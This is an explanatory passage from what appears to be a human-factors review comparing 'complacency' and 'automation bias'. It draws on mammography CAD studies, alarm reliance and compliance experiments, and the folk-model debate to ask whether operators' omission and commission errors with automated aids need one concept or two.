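### Missing and false marks on mammograms

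In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) had 20 professional readers in the UK examine mammograms from 60 women with the help of software that marks suspicious areas. Half of the women had cancer. The readers missed far more cancers than expected, so the researchers asked 19 other readers to examine the same mammograms without the software, to see whether the cases were simply difficult.

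The table shows how often readers made the right decision about whether to recall a woman for further tests.

| Mammograms | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, falsely marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Missing marks seem to have greatly increased readers' errors, while false marks on healthy breasts seem to have had no effect or even helped slightly. On this evidence, the software led readers to make omission errors but not commission errors.

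Some of the difference probably comes from the readers themselves, because Alberdi and colleagues could not assign them to the two groups at random. Readers without the software also did better on the cancers it had marked correctly, by nine percentage points. If that gap reflects a general difference between the groups, the missing marks could account for about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers. Six of the cancers may have been invisible on the mammograms. When the researchers left these out, readers with the software caught 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without it caught 54%.

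The study was a poor test of how false marks affect readers. Alberdi and colleagues designed it to examine the effect of missing marks, and the readers already knew the software from an earlier trial. According to an evaluation they cite, the software put about two marks on each case. Readers who see that many marks soon learn that most are false. An aid that rarely made false marks might have misled them more often.

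The researchers suggest that missing marks could have caused the missed cancers in two ways. Readers may have searched unmarked mammograms less carefully, which would be a failure to look. Or they may have looked and noticed something ambiguous, but taken the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless.

The recall rates fit both explanations. Readers without the software recalled 46% of the women with unmarked cancers and 12% of the healthy women with unmarked mammograms. If readers with the software had dismissed 54% of unmarked mammograms without a proper search and otherwise behaved the same way, they would have recalled 21% and 5.5%. They actually recalled 21% and 6%. But readers who searched every image and felt reassured by the lack of marks would also have recalled fewer women in both groups. Discounting can therefore cause omission errors too, although researchers usually consider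 it only for commission errors.

A later analysis suggests that false marks are less harmless than they seemed. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) reanalyzed the earlier trial, in which 50 readers had examined the same cases with and without the software. They looked at what each reader had marked on the mammograms as well as whether the reader recalled the woman, and concentrated on 45 women with cancer whom at least one reader had failed to recall.

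| | Change in how often readers marked the area | Change in how often they called it suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Cancerous area that the software did not correctly mark | −4.7 points | −3.7 points |
| Healthy area that the software falsely marked | +12.3 points | +4.9 points |

For individual areas, false marks influenced readers at least as much as missing marks did. The apparent difference between the two errors in the 2004 study may therefore be partly a result of counting only the final decision about each woman.

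False marks evidently drew attention to an area and sometimes raised suspicion, but they did not lead to more recalls for the wrong reason. Readers recalled a woman because of healthy tissue, without correctly identifying her cancer, 196 times both with and without the software. All of these women had cancer, so the analysis can't show how often false marks lead readers to recall healthy women.

### Reliance and compliance

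Alarm researchers have debated a similar question using the terms reliance and compliance. Reliance means taking no action while the aid is silent, and compliance means acting when it gives a signal. Too much reliance leads to omission errors, and too much compliance leads to something close to commission errors.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, explain why an ideal user would keep the two apart. How far to trust an alarm depends on its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that indicate a real fault. How far to trust silence depends on the negative predictive value, the share of silent periods in which nothing is wrong:

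positive predictive value = correct alarms / (correct alarms + false alarms)

negative predictive value = correct silences / (correct silences + misses)

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching for failures on a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups each had an aid that made many errors of a single kind, and they knew which kind to expect. The table shows how these two error-prone aids performed over 80 trials.

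| Aid | Correct alarms | False alarms | Correct silences | Misses | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 56% | 100% |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 40 | 32 | 100% | 56% |

The aid that was prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students using it didn't need to check the gauge unless the alarm sounded. But while the aid was silent, they tracked the target much less accurately than students with a perfect aid, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. False alarms had reduced both reliance and compliance, whereas misses reduced only reliance. Students with the miss-prone aid still acted on every correct alarm.

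Gaze data suggest the same. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they flew simulated drones with similar aids. As Dixon and colleagues describe the results, frequent false alarms drew people's gaze toward the raw data behind the alarms and away from their other tasks. False alarms can therefore make people look more at the data they would need to catch an event the aid misses.

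False alarms might have this wider effect only because people notice them more easily than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues tried to make the two equally noticeable. Sixty students viewed blurred grids of nine digits for two seconds each and decided whether each grid contained a 3. A red or green cue before each grid indicated whether it did, and after answering, the students learned whether they were right. The researchers measured reliance and compliance by how far each cue shifted a student's criterion from where it was without cues.

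Students complied with red cues about as much whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time. But they stopped relying on green cues when red cues were right 75% of the time instead of 95%, although green cues were right 90% of the time in both conditions. This imbalance appeared even though the display made both kinds of failure equally visible. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, so any doubt about the aid makes them wary when it indicates no threat. A later paper, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), describes reliance and compliance as "separate, but related, forms of trust".

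Each condition had 15 students, so the finding of no effect on compliance is tentative. Every grid appeared in front of the students for two seconds, so they had nothing to open or search for elsewhere. The experiment therefore shows how they used the cues, but it provides little evidence on whether distrusting an aid makes people look more.

A wrong diagnosis, unlike a false alarm, still correctly signals that something has failed. If the aid reports a nitrogen fault when the oxygen valve has failed, the operator has little reason to doubt the aid when it gives no alarm. That may be why wrong diagnoses did not increase monitoring in the 2006 AutoCAMS experiment, while false alarms increased it in Dixon and colleagues' experiment.

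### Two mechanisms or separate trust

Training can change one error and not the other, and there are two possible explanations. The errors may have different mechanisms, with people missing silent failures because they don't look back at the display and following wrong advice because of how they weigh it. Or people may withdraw attention in the same way in both cases, but where they withdraw it depends on how much they trust each function. If so, operators would look at the readings more often while the aid is silent after it has failed to raise an alarm, and would check its next diagnosis more thoroughly after it has given a wrong one.

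The AutoCAMS results fit separate trust somewhat better. Each kind of training changed how many readings people opened for the function that had failed. If commission errors came only from how people weigh advice, practice with wrong diagnoses need not have led them to open more readings. The students who followed the wrong diagnosis in Bahner and colleagues' experiment had also opened only about half of the readings they needed on earlier faults. But separate trust doesn't explain every error, since about one in five of these students had opened every reading that could have proved the diagnosis wrong.

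If the one-mechanism view assumes separate trust, it predicts that training will often reduce only one error, as the two-mechanism view does. Repeating the training experiments with larger groups would therefore strengthen the evidence for the crossed pattern but would not show which view explains it.

To decide between the explanations, an experimenter would also have to change the students' attention without changing their trust. For example, the experimenter could require half of the students to open and classify the relevant readings at set intervals and before every repair.

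| What the experimenter does | Two mechanisms | One mechanism with separate trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trains people with missed alarms | Omission errors fall | Omission errors fall |
| Trains people with wrong diagnoses | Commission errors fall | Commission errors fall |
| Makes people take in the readings | Omission errors fall, but commission errors remain common | Both errors fall |

Half of the students should face a missed alarm first and the other half a wrong diagnosis, because one failure can change how people respond to the next. The experiment would also need about 60 people in each group, roughly five times as many as Bahner and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in commission errors from 74% to 50%.

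## Arguments for one concept and for two

Even if an experiment showed which step fails before each error, researchers could disagree about whether the errors need one concept or two. Part of the disagreement is about what the terms mean, because researchers already use "complacency" and "automation bias" in incompatible ways. An older complaint is that "complacency" explains nothing, whichever errors it covers.

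### One unchecked repair under several definitions

Suppose the aid wrongly identifies the nitrogen valve as the fault, and the operator starts the repair without opening any of the four readings that would reveal the mistake. This is a commission error under the usual definition. Whether it is also complacency, automation bias or both depends on the classification scheme.

Some researchers treat complacency as a cause of error. Merritt and colleagues, for example, list commission errors among the failures that poor monitoring can produce. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model presents complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, so a repair made on an aid's wrong advice, without checking it, is an instance of both. Wickens and colleagues classify errors by what the aid did. In their scheme, wrong advice triggers automation bias and missing advice reveals complacency, so the repair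 counts as automation bias regardless of how many readings the operator opened.

| Usage | The skipped check | The wrong repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mosier and Skitka, 1996 | Automation bias | A consequence of automation bias |
| Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998 | A possible cause | Automation bias |
| Manzey and colleagues | Complacency toward the diagnostic function | A commission error, and so automation bias |
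| Wickens and colleagues | Makes no difference to the label | Automation bias |
| Lyell and Coiera | Reduced verification | Automation bias |
| Merritt and colleagues | Complacency | A consequence of complacency |
| Jovchevski and colleagues | Makes the bias weak, not strong | Automation bias, if the readings were easy to reach |
| Sánchez | Unclear | Automation bias, if "disregarding" readings includes never opening them |

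Mosier and Skitka's two usages differ on when the bias occurs. Under the 1996 definition, an operator who accepts a correct diagnosis without looking at the readings is already biased, whereas under the 1998 usage there is no bias until something goes wrong.

Recent writers have not settled on one scheme. Sánchez, in a review from October 2026, defines automation bias as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. Under the same heading, he discusses cancers that the AI failed to mark, but he calls them a different kind of system error. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, from 2025, traces both phenomena to excessive trust, so we would have to know how much the operator trusted the aid before we could classify the repair.

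Even the meaning of "omission error" varies. Merritt and colleagues describe it as a failure to act on an accurate signal. An operator who ignored an accurate oxygen alarm would fit that description, but one who missed a leak while the alarm was silent would fit it only if the pressure reading counts as a signal.

These differences in definition can change a study's results. A hypothetical study might record 100 errors: 50 events missed after too little monitoring, 30 wrong repairs after a skipped check, and 20 wrong repairs by people who had read the contrary evidence and could report it. If missed events and wrong repairs both count as automation bias, there are 100 cases. If only following wrong advice counts, there are 50, and if people must also have known of the contrary evidence, there are 20. Complacency accounts for 50 cases in Wickens and colleagues' scheme and 80 in Merritt and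 colleagues'. A reviewer who compared studies without noticing the definitions could find a fivefold difference in rates of automation bias between groups that had behaved identically.

### What a single concept would offer

A good argument for merging the concepts is that researchers could measure both lapses the same way, by comparing people's checks to a standard. The verification score already does this for diagnoses. An operator who opens one of four necessary readings scores 0.25.

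A similar score could cover periods when the aid is silent. If a leak takes 20 minutes to become dangerous and a repair takes five, the operator has to notice the leak within 15 minutes, and so should check the tank at least four times an hour. An operator who checks it only once an hour also scores 0.25.

The two scores would be less alike than they appear. The logic of the fault determines which readings can confirm a diagnosis, but how often an operator should look at the tank depends on how fast leaks develop and how much damage they do. Timing matters too, since an operator could meet an hourly quota by looking four times in ten minutes, then ignore the tank and miss the leak. Bahner and colleagues, for example, had a standard for checking diagnoses but none for monitoring while the aid was silent, so the shared measure is still mostly a proposal.

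Learned carelessness could also explain both errors, since checks that find nothing wrong can discourage people from watching a tank as well as from verifying a diagnosis. This explanation is simple, and it allows carelessness to develop at different speeds in the two tasks. An operator who should look at the tank every five minutes has 96 chances in an eight-hour shift to learn that looking was unnecessary. If the aid diagnoses one fault a week, the same operator has one chance a week to learn that verifying was unnecessary. A single concept would have to allow for an operator who is careless about the tank long before becoming careless about diagnoses.

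Merging the two concepts under one label would also stop researchers from counting the same missed leak once as complacency and again as automation bias. But researchers would still need to specify whether the aid was silent or wrong and whether the person had looked, and a broader term could make it easier to leave those details out.

### What two concepts would preserve

Complacency is a pattern of monitoring over time, whereas automation bias concerns how people use an aid's output to reach a decision. An operator can be complacent during an hour when nothing fails and no decision is needed, and might still weigh every diagnosis carefully when an alarm sounds. A colleague might check the tank exactly on schedule but accept every diagnosis without reading it. Calling both operators "over-reliant" would hide this difference, which a supervisor needs to know about.

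However, monitoring also involves decisions. An operator who keeps writing in the log may in effect have decided that the alarm's silence is enough evidence that the tank is sound. Monitoring and deciding are easiest to tell apart when they happen at different times, as they do at the console.

Another reason for two concepts is that silent automation doesn't prompt the operator to check, whereas a recommendation does but also suggests an answer. The natural remedies also differ. A scheduled reminder to check could help when the automation is silent, and hiding the recommendation until the operator has made a diagnosis could help when the advice is wrong.

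Mammography complicates this argument. A radiologist reading an image that the software has left unmarked gets no warning, but doesn't have to remember to look, because the image is on the screen and needs a decision. If the radiologist overlooks a cancer there, the error is complacency under Wickens and colleagues' scheme, because the aid failed to report something. If the concepts are instead divided into failures of monitoring and failures of decision-making, the error is automation bias. People who agree that there should be two concepts may therefore classify the same missed cancer differently.

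The most practical reason for keeping the concepts separate is that, in the training experiments, practice or instruction that reduced one error often had no clear effect on the other. If a hospital or airline treated both as a single hazard called "over-reliance on automation", it might train staff on cases where an alarm fails to sound, find that they miss fewer events, and wrongly conclude that it had also stopped them from following bad advice.

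Merging the two concepts also encourages general teaching about the limits of automation, but there is some reason to doubt that it is enough. Sánchez describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from a language model. In half the cases, one group's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, and that group reasoned less accurately than the other. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. It also tested only wrong suggestions, so it can't show whether physicians need separate training for problems the model fails to mention.

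Different remedies don't require different concepts. An organization could recognize one kind of carelessness and still keep separate training records for alarms and diagnoses. But the people who write safety procedures often work from the names of hazards, so separate names may keep them from prescribing one remedy for both problems, even though a unified theory would not itself cause that mistake.

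### The folk-model objection

Some critics would question the concept of complacency before asking how it relates to automation bias. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used automation-induced complacency as their main example of a folk model, roughly an everyday explanation presented as science. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no result can refute them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

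Definitions of complacency give some support to the first charge. In *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron (2019) reviewed research that uses the term in several senses. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports, defines it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tied the potential for complacency to "premature cognitive commitment". Kaber and Endsley (1997) equated complacency with over-trust in computers, and listed failure to notice system changes separately, as a decline in vigilance. Saying that the operator missed the leak because of "complacency", "over-trust" or "self-satisfaction" names a cause that nobody has measured.

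The second charge applies when researchers infer complacency from the error, the circularity that Merritt and colleagues criticize, because every outcome then fits.

One of Gawron's examples illustrates the third charge. Ropelewski (1996) cited the 1992 crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as an example of pilots becoming too reliant on automation. As Gawron retells it, the airplane was low and slow over rising terrain, with too little power to climb, and the automation prevented the pilot from raising the nose because the airplane would have stalled. These details don't establish that the pilots checked a particular display less often than some standard required, so "complacency" adds little to the account of the crash.

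Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers focus more on the characteristics of performance and less on uncertain states of mind. At the console, that would mean reporting that the operator had not opened the tank screen for 40 minutes. The verification score is this kind of measure. It also answers the second charge, because complete checking before an error would show that skipped readings did not cause it.

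### The reply of 2008

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008), in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, defended the three concepts in their title against Dekker, Hollnagel and David Woods. They argued that the concepts are supported by a large body of experiments, falsifiable and distinct from performance. Researchers can measure them through behavior, physiology and self-reports, and supplement the measurements with computer models.

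The last point matters for complacency, which was not one of the three concepts they set out to defend. The general reply supports the concept of complacency only where researchers have measured people's monitoring before a failure and found that it predicts who will miss the failure.

The argument continues. In *Ergonomics & Human factors*, de Winter and Eisma (2024) claimed that the field's terms are internally inconsistent and predict little. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025) responded in *Human factors and ergonomics* that the 2008 paper had "thoroughly debunked" the folk-model critique. They cited a review of 243 studies of situation awareness. Of the studies that used objective measures, 89% found that these measures predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46.

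de Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, cited another meta-analysis that put the correlation at 0.26. These figures correspond to about 21% and 7% of the variation in performance. More importantly, they argued that predicting performance doesn't establish that a concept is valid, because people's ratings of themselves almost always correlate with performance at between 0.2 and 0.5. Researchers also have to show that low situation awareness differs from, say, being distracted or forgetful. This seems right, and "thoroughly debunked" seems too strong, since a large literature can accumulate around a concept that duplicates another one.

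Complacency has a mixed record on that test. Gawron describes a 2001 experiment by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students monitored an automated system while tracking a target and managing fuel by hand. Scores on a questionnaire about complacency potential correlated at 0.71 with scores for everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts, and at 0.60 with proneness to boredom. Students with high complacency scores did worse at both monitoring and tracking. If they had moved their attention from monitoring to tracking, they should have tracked better. The questionnaire may have identified students who were inattentive with or without automation.

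Merritt and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire partly because the old one mainly covered trust in particular technologies. In an online sample of 475 people, the ten new questions formed two scales, one about using automation to ease workload and one about monitoring it. The workload scale correlated moderately with the old questionnaire, but the monitoring scale did not. Only the monitoring scale correlated significantly (−0.42) with hypothetical complacency, which they measured by asking people how often they would check automation in imagined situations.

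The researchers found that two questionnaires for the same trait measured different things, which is a kind of progress that the folk-model critique would not lead us to expect. But their study only relates what people say about monitoring in general to what they say they would do in particular cases. Merritt and colleagues recommend testing the new scale with eye tracking.

### Whether "attention" is another relabeling

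If the only evidence that the operator withdrew attention is that they missed the leak, replacing "complacency" with "withdrawn attention" again renames the error without explaining it.

The term "attention" explains more when it refers to overt attention. The SEEV model separates the influences on where people look and makes predictions that researchers can test with an eye tracker. The claim that the operator stopped opening the tank screen after the log became busy is similarly specific. Appealing to covert attention is riskier unless researchers have an independent test of what the person took in.

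The one-mechanism view also becomes true by definition if we define "attention" too broadly. The word can mean where people look, how thoroughly they process what they see, or how much influence it has on their decision. In the last sense, an operator who reads an abnormal oxygen flow, understands it and gives it too little weight has "withdrawn attention" from it. Every commission error that a person could have avoided by using the readings then counts as a failure of attention. To keep the question open, "attention" has to exclude the weight people give to information they have understood.

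A stricter solution is to define a concept as whatever a particular instrument measures. De Winter and Eisma write that de Winter teaches workload this way, so that a larger pupil means a higher workload within a carefully defined experiment. Complacency could likewise mean only a low verification score. That would prevent vague appeals to a state of mind, but it would multiply concepts, since a low verification score and a short dwell time would be two kinds of complacency. It would also leave no way to ask whether clicking on a reading is a good measure of attending to it, which is the main uncertainty about the AutoCAMS errors.

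### Naming the outcome and the mechanism separately

A compromise is to keep two names for the errors and describe the mechanism separately in each case. "Omission error" and "commission error" are suitable names because an observer can usually apply them without knowing what the operator was thinking. The description of the mechanism would cover which information the operator needed, how much of it they opened, and what they could report about it.

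For example, if two operators both repaired the wrong valve, one record might read "commission error, none of four readings opened", and the other "commission error, all four opened, contradiction correctly reported". Most of the schemes in the table would call both repairs automation bias, but the first operator needs a reason to check the readings, while the second needs a reason to believe them. The same form would also distinguish between two radiologists who made the same omission error by missing a cancer, one who never looked at the tumor and one who looked but took the lack of a mark as reassurance.

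Researchers could keep the older terms under this approach. "Complacency" could describe checking below a stated standard, and "automation bias" could describe substituting the aid's output for other information. The unchecked repair would involve both, but researchers could count it once because neither term would name the error itself. They could also test whether one mechanism produces both errors without assuming the answer in their definitions.

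The disadvantage is that the records require evidence workplaces often lack. An investigator at an ordinary control room has no click log and may know only what the aid reported and what the operator did. Even in AutoCAMS, the mechanism would remain "unknown" for the 11 students who erred after a complete check and were never questioned.
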